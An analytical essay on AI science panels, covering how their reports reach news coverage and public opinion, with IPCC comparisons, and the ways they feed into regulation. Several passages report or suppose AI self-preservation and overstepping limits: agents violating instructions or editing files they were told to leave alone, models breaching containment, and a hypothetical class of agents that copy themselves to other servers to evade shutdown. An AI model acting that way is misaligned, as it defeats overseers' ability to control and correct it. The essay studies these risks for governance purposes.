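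Rishi Bommasani, who helped lead the writing of the California report, has reached a similar position from the other side of the debate. In 2024 he and 16 others wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues criticised that article as vague and objected that it did not disclose five authors' ties to companies. By 2025 Bommasani and a wider group were arguing that governments should not remain idle while evidence is limited, and should use policy to produce evidence faster. They wanted incentives for testing before release, more public disclosure and monitoring of harm after release. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who may break a company's terms of service when they test its safeguards.

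The California report accepts as evidence modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, as well as harm that has already occurred. The two groups therefore agree on much of what governments should do now, though Casper and colleagues worry more about calls for evidence becoming a pretext for delay. Casper and Bommasani both belong to the Safety Report's writing group, so it includes people from each side.

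In the invented example, suppose that a reporting rule costs 0.5 and raises *r* from 0.3 to 0.5 by revealing the danger sooner. If the chance of harm is 10%, waiting is worth 4.1 with the reporting rule and 2.6 without it, while acting at once is worth 3. If the chance is 3%, the reporting rule raises the value of waiting from 0.78 to 0.88. The two ministers can therefore both support the reporting rule, although they disagree about the probability of harm and about the stronger rule.

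Some developers will object that reporting is burdensome or that it will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that major companies have already promised to carry out many of these measures, and that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded legislators. The second reply is convincing, because a democracy has little reason to shield itself from information about a product. They are less convincing when they call the downside of registering models practically negligible. A government register of frontier models could attract spies, and forms that are easy for a large company to fill in may take up much of a small company's time.

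Rules that produce evidence help least when harm would be sudden and irreversible. If a late rule could prevent only a tenth of the harm even with good reporting, waiting would be worth 0.6 in the 10% case, before subtracting the cost of the reporting, while acting now would be worth 3. A government may therefore have to impose restrictions before anyone can prove the danger is real. For slower harms, reporting gives a government time to respond, but officials can also treat each new report as a reason to ask for another. Legislators could make this harder by agreeing beforehand which findings would require a decision.

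## What panel reports do to public attention to risk

Research on climate change suggests that a scientific report changes the news for a week or two, and that telling people what scientists think changes their views on policy very little. The AI panels and their critics both assume that reports change public opinion. The panels write mainly for governments but also hope to reach voters. Maria Ressa told reporters at the launch of the UN Panel's report in July 2026 that the public were "never far from our minds". Speaking for herself and not as co-chair, she added that if governments failed to act, journalists would have to "bring it to the people", according to the United Nations transcript. Critics fear that reports will alarm voters into demanding bad rules.

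### Four effects that can come apart

A report could have four effects on the public:

1. Journalists may publish more about the risk.
2. People may come to consider the risk more likely or more serious.
3. People may come to believe that more experts agree about it.
4. People may become readier to support regulation.

The launch of a panel report gives editors a fixed date, a document and scientists to quote. Readers of the resulting stories may learn about a danger, or may simply think of it more often and so judge it more common. A panel with members from dozens of countries gives the impression that experts agree, even to people who never open its report. Support for a rule may grow if readers conclude both that the danger is real and that the rule would reduce it.

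None of these changes guarantees another. A reader can see a headline and disbelieve it, or accept that scientists agree and still worry more about the rent. Someone who becomes frightened of AI may still oppose regulation out of distrust of the government. Suppose 30% of adults see a story about a report, a fifth of those become more worried, and a quarter of the newly worried come to support a rule they had opposed. Support for the rule would then rise by 1.5% of adults. But a minister who sees the front pages may act before any voters change their minds, because she expects them to care.

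### How long an IPCC report stays in the news

The IPCC published a major report on the physical science of climate change in August 2021. Australian outlets ran 816 stories about it on the first day, according to figures in Crikey (2021). Two days later they ran 270, and two days after that fewer than 100. The report ranked fifth among the week's stories in Australia by time near the top of news websites, behind three Covid lockdowns and a Covid exposure in the town of Byron Bay.

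The effect lasted slightly longer in German newspapers. In an average week between 1990 and 2021, about 1.6% of the articles in nine of them dealt with climate change. An IPCC publication raised that share by about 0.6 percentage points in the week it appeared and by 1.1 points over two weeks. The annual UN climate conferences added 2.6 points over five weeks. These estimates allow for extreme weather, elections and growing general interest in the subject. IPCC publications also led to wider coverage of climate change, with about 1.3 extra articles on the subject for every extra article on the IPCC itself.

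If AI followed the same pattern, the annual Global Dialogue would hold attention longer than the UN Panel's report. But the climate conferences last about two weeks and attract presidents and prime ministers, while the Dialogue lasts at most two days.

People tend to look up a risk more often when it is in the news more. *The Spanish population's interest in climate change based on Internet searches* compared internet searches with news bulletins on Spain's public broadcaster from 2016 to 2021. When the bulletins carried more climate stories than average, search interest in "climate change" was about twice as high. The bulletins may have prompted some of these searches, but a heatwave or a protest could have increased both coverage and searches.

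News coverage of a panel report depends partly on the report's subject. Saffron O'Neill and colleagues studied how British and American newspapers, broadcasters and Twitter users presented the three parts of the IPCC's Fifth Assessment in 2013 and 2014. Coverage of the part on physical science was the most contested, and included stories about whether the science was settled and about the political fight over it. In covering the part on impacts, journalists often presented climate change as a disaster or a threat to security. The part on reducing emissions got far less coverage than the other two.

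By 2022, news coverage of ways to cut emissions was becoming more hopeful. *Media response to 2022 IPCC report suggests shift to 'solutions-based reporting'* (Keating, 2025) describes a study by Wetts, Painter and Loy of 66 articles on popular British and American news sites. The articles mostly kept to the messages the IPCC was promoting, and 70% mentioned that ways to cut emissions were available. By contrast, about half of 56 popular social media posts mentioned no solutions, and many expressed hopelessness. Painter told Keating that the sample was small largely because the media had shown little interest in the report. An AI panel that compared ways to reduce a danger might likewise get calmer but less extensive coverage.

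### Telling people that experts agree

Many people underestimate how much climate scientists agree, so researchers have tested what happens when people learn the true figure. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) describes an experiment with 10,527 people. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. A second group read this and also that 88% agree that climate change is a crisis. A control group read neither message.

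The researchers report effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of answers. If answers follow a bell curve, *d* converts to the chance that a random person who read the message scores higher than a random person who did not. A message with no effect would give 50%. The table shows the results for the 97% message.

| Outcome | Cohen's *d* | Chance that a reader scores higher |
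|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 63.0% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 52.8% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 51.7% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 51.4% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 50.6% |

People therefore learned the fact, but their other views changed little. The data fit the hypothesis of no effect on support for action about 1.6 times better than the hypothesis of an effect. This is weak evidence, but the confidence interval (−0.03 to 0.08) includes only small effects. Adding a statement about a crisis raised readers' estimates of how many scientists saw one, but it did not make readers more worried or more willing to support action than the simpler message did.

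The experiment may understate the effect of telling people about expert consensus. The participants were unusually well educated and, before the experiment, estimated agreement among climate scientists at 85% on average, so most had little to learn. They also read the message only once. Some American studies have found that a change in perceived agreement indirectly increases support for action. The message worked best on people who trusted climate scientists less or leaned to the right, because their estimates had further to rise. This is evidence against the fear that expert agreement provokes a backlash among sceptics.

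AI panels have no consensus figure like 97% to report. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 types of risk, the three that most concerned them for the years up to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), concentration of power (23.5%), and disinformation and influence (22.1%). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so they chose even the top risk only about twice as often as chance would predict. A panel can truthfully tell the public that experts see serious risks, but not that they agree on which matters most.

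### Polls on AI

Americans became more worried about AI before either panel had published anything. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said yes was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in the summer of 2023. The rise to 52% came after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 and before the Bletchley summit in November 2023.

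The first full International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025. The share of US adults who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025, so the report caused no visible rise. Pew's question was not about catastrophes, and the survey could miss a change among the few people who follow such reports. Still, a report that greatly alarmed the public would probably have raised the figure somewhat.

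The same panel reports are available everywhere, yet public concern varies widely by country. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. National politics, the economy and people's own experience with AI must explain most of a gap that large.

Support for regulation was already high in spring 2025, when 80% of American adults told Gallup they wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. A panel could hardly raise that number much. It might have more effect on support for a particular rule, such as mandatory testing, once people know the rule's drawbacks and what it could prevent.

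Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in advocacy and communications, argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, a panel that wanted to raise public concern would do better to write about unemployment than about losing control of AI.

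### One finding on its way to the headlines

In the executive summary of its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned of possible "catastrophic outcomes". A few lines later, it wrote that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will obey instructions, and that cases of disobedience are accumulating. Newspapers reported the two statements as one.

| Where it appeared | Wording | What changed |
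|---|---|---|
| The Panel's report | "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" | |
| Yoshua Bengio in the press release | Science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm" | AI in general replaces agents, and catastrophe replaces disobedience |
| First sentence of the Reuters story | "no guarantees the technology will not cause catastrophic harm" | Bengio's statement becomes the Panel's warning |
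| Page title at The Jerusalem Post | "catastrophic harm to science" | Science becomes the victim |

Bengio himself made the largest change, in the United Nations press release (2026). The sentence in the report rests on observed cases, while his statement concerns a harm that has not happened. An agent that edits a file it was told to leave alone has violated an instruction, but it has not caused a catastrophe. His statement is defensible as his own view, and the Panel did warn of catastrophe elsewhere.

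Reuters then attributed the warning to the Panel as a whole. The Straits Times ran the story under Reuters' headline, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. That headline is closer to the report than the story's first sentence, because the Panel did write that catastrophic outcomes were possible. Newspapers in other countries, including The Express Tribune in Pakistan and Business Standard in India, published the same text, so Reuters' choice of emphasis reached readers across Asia within hours.

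The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science* also carried the Reuters text. That title, which is used in browsers and shared links, is wrong. The headline above the article is correct, stating that AI is outpacing scientific understanding. Somebody probably merged two parts of the article's first sentence, which mentions both scientific understanding and catastrophic harm. A person who saw only the shared link would have read a claim that no scientist on the Panel had made.

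Other outlets also strengthened the claim. Shein's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026) called the lack of a guarantee the assessment's "startling conclusion" and misdated the report. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* attributed a phrase of Ressa's to the study. *'The science is here'* (2026), by the UN's own journalists at UN News, listed among the Panel's warnings that agents "will soon complete" tasks that take programmers days or weeks, but omitted the Panel's condition that the current rate of improvement continue. The dpa-AFX story repeated the list almost word for word, also without the condition.

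Some journalists were more careful. Rudaw, a Kurdish broadcaster, quoted the sentence about agents exactly, although its article opened with a broader claim about human control of AI. Reuters also gave editors a balanced second article, which The Standard published as *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. It attributed the statement about catastrophic harm to Bengio, and included the harms to mental health and AI's errors in translating less common languages.

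The same thing has happened with climate reports. According to Axios' *Internet response to dire UN climate report was muted vs. 2018* (2021), the two stories about the 2021 IPCC report that drew the most reactions on social media both had "code red for humanity" in their headlines. The phrase came from António Guterres, not from the IPCC. Those two stories accounted for more than a fifth of all the reactions Axios counted. The people who launch a report can therefore shape its coverage more than the scientists who wrote it. A panel could reduce this effect by quoting its own findings in the press release.

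Ressa also told reporters that the report as a whole was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". But the less worried members had to compromise too, so some of the findings may express more concern than those members have.

### Whether frontier risks crowd out present harms

In 2023 an editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Critics of such talk argue that attention is limited, so fears of extinction leave less of it for biased algorithms, deepfakes and lost jobs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly creates hype, attracts investment and makes technology executives more prominent, and these effects supposedly distract from harm that AI is already doing.

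Each step is open to doubt. The success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and it may have caused the talk of existential risk as well. Hype about a technology can also draw attention to its faults. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* accepts that discussion of existential risk can distract if it is abstract, concerns only systems that do not yet exist and explicitly plays down current harms. The UN Panel's summary covers child abuse images, deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots before it turns to catastrophes, so it does not fit that description.

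The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

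People who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not become consistently less worried about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they rated AI as more capable of causing those too, by 0.18 points. In the second, however, readers of existential-risk headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. This result did not appear in the larger third experiment.

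The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none were true, about three would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, on average. The single result that supports distraction is therefore weak evidence, as is any single result against it. The stronger evidence is the overall pattern, in which participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

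People who fill in a questionnaire can give every danger a high score, but a newspaper has one front page and a ministry has a fixed number of staff, so they have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point in a review of the evidence. The experiments are evidence against the idea that individuals are distracted from present harms, but they leave open whether institutions neglect those harms when they set agendas, distribute funding and choose which experts to hear.

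Some anecdotal evidence suggests that institutions neglect other harms from AI when they focus on existential risk. A former OECD official complained in IPS Journal that a UN Security Council meeting on the existential risks of AI left out its effects on workers, inequality, young people's mental health and violence against women online. The Council's mandate of peace and security explains much of the omission, but the case still shows that the choice of venue can exclude a subject regardless of public opinion.

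The Reuters stories are a similar example on a smaller scale. In the article with the headline about catastrophe, the agency gave present harms about half a sentence and mentioned neither the deaths linked to chatbots nor the child abuse images. The National, an Emirati newspaper, quoted the Panel's passage on those deaths in full. Reuters readers and readers of The National would have come away with different ideas of what the report was mainly about.

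### Whether the alarm is out of proportion

To show that a report causes excessive alarm, critics would need to know how worried people became and how worried they ought to be. The second is harder to know, because the UN Panel has given no probability for the gravest risks. How worried people ought to be also depends on how severe the risks are. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, argues that a large enough danger deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

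On the available evidence, the public is hard to alarm. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read five frightening headlines in a row, and their responses shifted by about a quarter of a point. Most people would see one or two such headlines in a week, among many on other subjects. Repeated coverage over several years might have a larger effect, but a single experiment cannot measure that.

The charge is stronger against headlines than against public opinion. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* were concerned about many dangers, but the best-known story about the July report was about catastrophe. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was similarly selective in September when it titled its press release on the breach at Hugging Face *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident*. In the text, the Panel described neglect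 of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson and called the possibility that training gives agents goals of their own "more insidious and grave", but the title refers only to the second kind of danger.

### Fatigue

Frequent warnings might also make people stop listening, but engagement with IPCC reports has not fallen steadily. Stories about the 2021 report drew 985,000 likes, comments and shares in three days, compared with 1.76 million for the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming and 286,000 for a 2019 report on land. Axios suggested in 2021 that the drop from 2018 was a sign of fatigue, but the 2021 figure was more than three times the 2019 one. The subject of a report, its novelty and the competing news probably matter more than the number of earlier reports.

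The longer German record is also evidence against fatigue, at least among journalists. IPCC publications had no measurable effect on climate coverage in the 1990s. They added about 0.8 percentage points between 2002 and 2011, and about 1.1 points in the following decade. Newspapers had become more interested in climate change generally, so more editors were ready to use each new report.

Repetition can also weaken a message. In the 27-country experiment, the consensus message had less effect on people who already knew it. People who already accept a fact have nothing to update, so the smaller effect doesn't necessarily mean they were bored. An AI panel that repeats every year that capabilities are outpacing governance will therefore tell its regular readers less that is new each time, though the message may still be news to everyone else. The September brief avoided this problem by applying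 the July finding about disobedient agents to a real incident.

A report can also sustain public attention indirectly, by encouraging protest. According to Axios, the IPCC's 2018 report helped fuel the youth climate movement associated with Greta Thunberg. In the German newspapers, climate protests raised coverage for about four weeks, twice as long as IPCC publications did, and produced more than three times as many additional articles on climate change as on the protests themselves. Experiments that question people minutes after showing them a message cannot detect this influence. No comparable movement has yet taken up the AI panels' findings, and Trippenbach and colleagues' results suggest that one would be more likely to form around jobs or children than around extinction.

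### Who would fill the silence

Without panels, the public would still hear about AI risk, because companies talk about it often. In May 2023, the heads of leading AI firms signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They signed it 20 months before the first full Safety Report was published, during the period when American concern rose most. It is hard to blame panels for public fear when so much of it came before the report and some of the most alarming statements came from the industry.

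A company can gain attention by calling its model dangerous, but has reason to call the danger remote when it faces a new law. Ressa pointed out at the launch that developers had begun to hold back models that exceeded risk thresholds, but that each company defined its own and nobody outside verified them. When a developer announces that a model is too dangerous to release, journalists can do little more than repeat or doubt the claim.

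The Security Council meeting shows what a panel can add. According to IPS Journal, the invited speakers were technology executives and Bengio, the only one from outside the industry. No women or civil society representatives spoke. Without the UN Panel, the Council might have invited another independent scientist, or it might have heard only from executives. But one co-chair with strong opinions of his own does little to balance the executives, and the IPS Journal writer thought Ressa should have been there too.

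A panel also gives reporters somebody to question. At the July briefing, after the American government had temporarily withdrawn two of Anthropic's models, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio and Ressa declined to make a recommendation, but Ressa pointed to a passage in the report about one of the withdrawn models, Mythos. A reporter on a deadline could use that passage to check what the company and the government had said.

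The Panel has published two documents since July, while developers make announcements every week, so it cannot match them in volume. Its advantage is that it can compare claims from several firms and describe how strong the evidence is for each. This helps the public only if journalists can find the comparison when a company makes its next claim, which may be months after news coverage of the Panel's report has ended.

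## Ways to connect AI panels to regulation

News coverage of a panel's report fades within weeks, so the report is likely to affect rules only if somebody in government has a reason to open it again. Governments can create that reason in several ways, some of which give the experts far more influence than others. These range from arrangements that let ministers ignore a report to treaties in which states agree in advance that a scientific finding will change their obligations.

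### Reports that governments may ignore

No government has to reply to the International AI Safety Report. Its first full edition came out shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where US Vice-President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration, although Britain had commissioned the report. The three summits in Britain, South Korea and France led only to non-binding pledges, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*.

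A report that governments may ignore can still influence them. Pouget and colleagues give the example of the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that Britain commissioned and published in 2006. The UN drew on it although no formal procedure connected the two. Governments that dislike a report can also record their objections, as Ireland's representative did in a published dissent that called the tone of the Safety Report's interim edition "excessively negative". But this arrangement mostly helps officials who already want to act.

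### Reports timed for negotiations

The UN Panel must present its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so diplomats from rich and poor countries receive the same assessment just before they meet. Its September brief on the Hugging Face breach also came out in time for the General Assembly.

Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel does not control the political calendar it writes for. Its members may therefore have to publish a finding before they have finished checking it, or hold back one that is ready.

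The Dialogue also puts little pressure on governments, because its co-chairs write the closing summary and no delegation has to accept or reject a finding. States could strengthen the link between findings and regulation without a treaty by asking the co-chairs to record which governments dispute each main finding and which plan to act on it. Governments could still do nothing, but their inaction would be public.

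### Principles that a legislature takes up

California has the best-documented case of experts changing a law on frontier AI, although its working group served only one state. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025, and it became law later that year. At first the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, about three weeks after the working group's final report, Wiener added duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and said he was following the group's recommendations. Legislators also credited the group in the law's opening findings.

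That is better evidence of influence than the order of events alone, because Wiener changed his draft and cited the experts as the reason. But he hardly needed them for the ideas, since his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, already required safety plans. The experts gave him a set of demands that Newsom would find awkward to reject, because Newsom had asked for their advice.

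Legislators still had to turn the principles into rules. Large developers must now assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades human control, according to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. They must also report critical safety incidents, which include the theft of a model's weights and some losses of control, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). The legislature defined a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The experts had discussed how to choose thresholds but had not recommended those figures, and the computing figure was already in the vetoed bill.

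Any legislature could use an international panel's report in the same way and keep full control of the result, but it could also adopt only the principles it finds convenient. Experts may also change their minds after a law has passed. California's law deals with this by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the main definitions every year from 2027.

### Warnings that a regulator must consider

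The European Union gives experts a formal way to prompt its regulator to act. Under the AI Act, the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 people on 1 June 2026. According to the Commission, members serve renewable two-year terms and may not work for AI providers.

The panel can issue a "qualified alert" on two grounds, which ai-act-law.eu sets out in its text of Article 90. The experts must have reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that satisfy those conditions if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lays down the procedure:

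1. Members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative.
2. At least a simple majority of the panel must vote for it, which means 31 members if all 60 seats are filled.
3. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The alert must give the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the office may ask for more information first.
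5. If the office decides to act, it informs a board of member states' representatives and then begins. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

An alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the provider to reduce the risk. The Commission can also designate the model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties on risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The experts can force a decision within weeks, but the Commission chooses whether to use these powers.

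The regulation requires the AI Office to give the panel its reasons when it refuses a request to obtain information from a company, but not when it closes an alert. The office could therefore close an alert without explanation to avoid a quarrel with a company. A duty to publish its reasons, with trade secrets removed, would strengthen the link between the panel and regulation without giving the experts any power to decide.

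The alerts have had a slow start. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on them for a year, until its full powers over these models began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so the experts were in place for only the last two months of that period. No qualified alert appears to have become public by early December.

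The experts have been useful in a less formal way. After a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, they contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. Such requests are legally binding, and the Commission can fine a provider for incorrect or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

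It is less clear how far the regulator can act on what it learns, and a warning is of little use if the regulator has no power over the model concerned. The recent breaches happened while companies were testing their models. Four members of the European Parliament say current rules do not cover research, testing or development, while a Commission spokesman says the Act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports both views and adds that the AI Office has only about 125 staff. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts have similar doubts about how far the EU's powers extend.

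### Findings that set thresholds in a binding agreement

States can also agree in advance what will follow from a scientific finding. The parties to the ozone treaty came close to this when they agreed that they could tighten its controls by vote after each assessment. The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances is a clearer example. The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses whether a substance is dangerous enough to control, and its assessment is "determinative as to medical and scientific matters". A commission of 53 states then votes on whether to restrict the substance, and may also consider economic, social and legal factors.

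Governments therefore cannot overrule the experts on the science, but they make the final decision on the rule. They have used this freedom under an older drug treaty with a similar procedure. In 2020, the commission accepted one WHO recommendation on cannabis by 27 votes to 25 and adopted none of the others.

Frontier AI has no such agreement. The nearest proposal is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway launched in September. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A stronger agreement could go beyond convening states and require outside tests or stricter security as soon as a panel confirmed that a model had crossed a threshold.

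Deciding early is attractive because states would accept the consequence before they knew whose company it would affect. But companies and governments would have more reason to lobby a panel whose findings changed the law automatically, and members might hesitate to report a danger if a mistaken warning would halt a product.

### One finding under each arrangement

Suppose a panel finds that a class of models can evade shutdown. When testers tried to switch off agents built on these models, some of the agents copied themselves to another server and kept working. Before publishing the finding, the panel must make several judgements, including how often an agent must succeed to count as able to evade shutdown and which models belong to the class. What happens next depends on how the panel is connected to regulation.

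| Arrangement | Who decides whether the finding stands | Who decides on the response | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report that governments may ignore | The chair of the Safety Report | Each government | Nothing |
| Report timed for a negotiation | The UN Panel's members | Governments, alone or together | The Panel presents its report and diplomats discuss it |
| Principles for a legislature | The experts, though legislators may disagree | Legislators, then whoever enforces the law | Nothing until a law passes |
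| Formal warning to a regulator | A majority of the EU panel, then the AI Office | The AI Office and the Commission | The office acts or closes the alert within two weeks |
| Threshold in a binding agreement | The expert body that the agreement names | States, when they write the agreement | The consequence that states chose in advance |

An alert from the EU's experts has to concern a particular model and identify its provider, so they could not simply forward a finding about a whole class of models. They would need evidence on each model, which might come from tests that only the developer had run. The UN Panel could not send an alert. Bengio sits on both panels, so he could raise the UN Panel's finding with the EU's experts, but he would need at least 30 of them to vote with him.

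False alarms matter more as the link between a panel and regulation gets stronger. Imagine that a panel tests 50 models, of which two can evade shutdown. Its test flags a dangerous model 90% of the time and a safe one 5% of the time. On average it will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 2.4 safe ones, so more than half of its warnings will be wrong. That is tolerable if a warning, such as an EU alert, leads a regulator to ask questions, which will soon clear most of the safe models. It is much less tolerable if a treaty automatically takes every flagged model off the market.

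### What AI panels have influenced so far

In the autumn of 2026, experts' warnings and proposals for rules came close together, but the timing does not show that the warnings led to the proposals. The UN Panel released its brief on 21 September, the same day that 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, signed the Finnish and Norwegian call. The leaders wanted companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory tests before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and specifies no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

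The leaders must have settled the text of their call before the brief came out, and the text mentions neither AI panel. It refers to recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards and to warnings from "leading scientists and executives". According to *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*, published by the Romanian outlet DCNews, the call's sponsors pointed to the Hugging Face breach. The breach therefore explains the call better than the brief about the breach does. Officials who drafted the call may have read the Panel's July report, but the text gives no sign of it.

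Two days later, France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI. Bengio spoke there as co-chair of the UN Panel, which shows that the Panel gives its leaders access to the people who could make rules. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He also called for licences for frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026), though the Panel itself may not engage in such advocacy.

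The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted some of the same things. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for rapid incident reports and common standards for measuring capabilities, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for ways to verify what states and companies are doing. If governments adopt an international reporting system, nobody will be able to credit the Panel alone, because governments will have heard the idea from scientists, companies and other governments within the same week.

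About 400 individual researchers from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed the scientists' letter of 13 October. They called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents. They also wanted developers to keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. The Azerbaijani news agency Report covered the letter in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), its version of a Reuters story. A government would be wrong to treat the letter as a panel's finding, because the signatories, though well qualified, did not weigh opposing evidence or send drafts to reviewers as a panel would.

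*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and companies made further pledges in Paris on 9 November to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings of serious incidents. On 23 November, António Guterres asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, The Times of Israel, 2026). The UN Panel's next annual report is due by May 2027, about halfway through that year. If states act on his request, the Panel will have an actual negotiation to inform for the first time.

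So far, the EU's panel has the clearest record of influence on regulation, because a regulator put the panel's questions into binding requests. That influence is modest, and the panel has a legal connection to an enforcement office. The two international panels have contributed to the discussion but have had no documented effect on a binding rule.

### Rules made without a panel

The American government has acted several times without waiting for a panel. In June 2026, an export-control directive made Anthropic withdraw two models, including Mythos. The same month, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release. The order rejected mandatory licences, according to GCSP. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on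 safety measures, but it has no formal means of enforcement and so does not count as regulation.

These cases show that a government with power over the developers can move faster than any panel. But Tucker and colleagues object that officials imposed and lifted the directive at their own discretion instead of following a process set by law. Customers could not tell what would have to change before the models returned, and EU regulators needed months to get access to Mythos for testing.

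Experts can review an emergency order after officials issue it if there is no time beforehand. A legislature could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to submit their evidence to a panel within, say, 30 days. Officials could still act quickly, and companies and the public would learn whether the evidence justified the suspension.

### The American objection

The United States voted against the UN Panel's membership in February 2026. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that her country would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way", according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security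 Council of security risks* reports that Trump told the General Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

The objection about authority is weak when applied to the Panel's present role, since the Panel cannot dictate anything and an American official who thinks its report is wrong can disregard it. The objection has much more force against an agreement under which a panel's findings would automatically change the law, because American voters cannot remove the members of an international panel. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the parties to the ozone treaty as law that American courts could enforce, partly because of constitutional doubts about handing lawmaking to an international body. A state with this worry can ask for a right to opt out, or require its own legislature to approve each new threshold.

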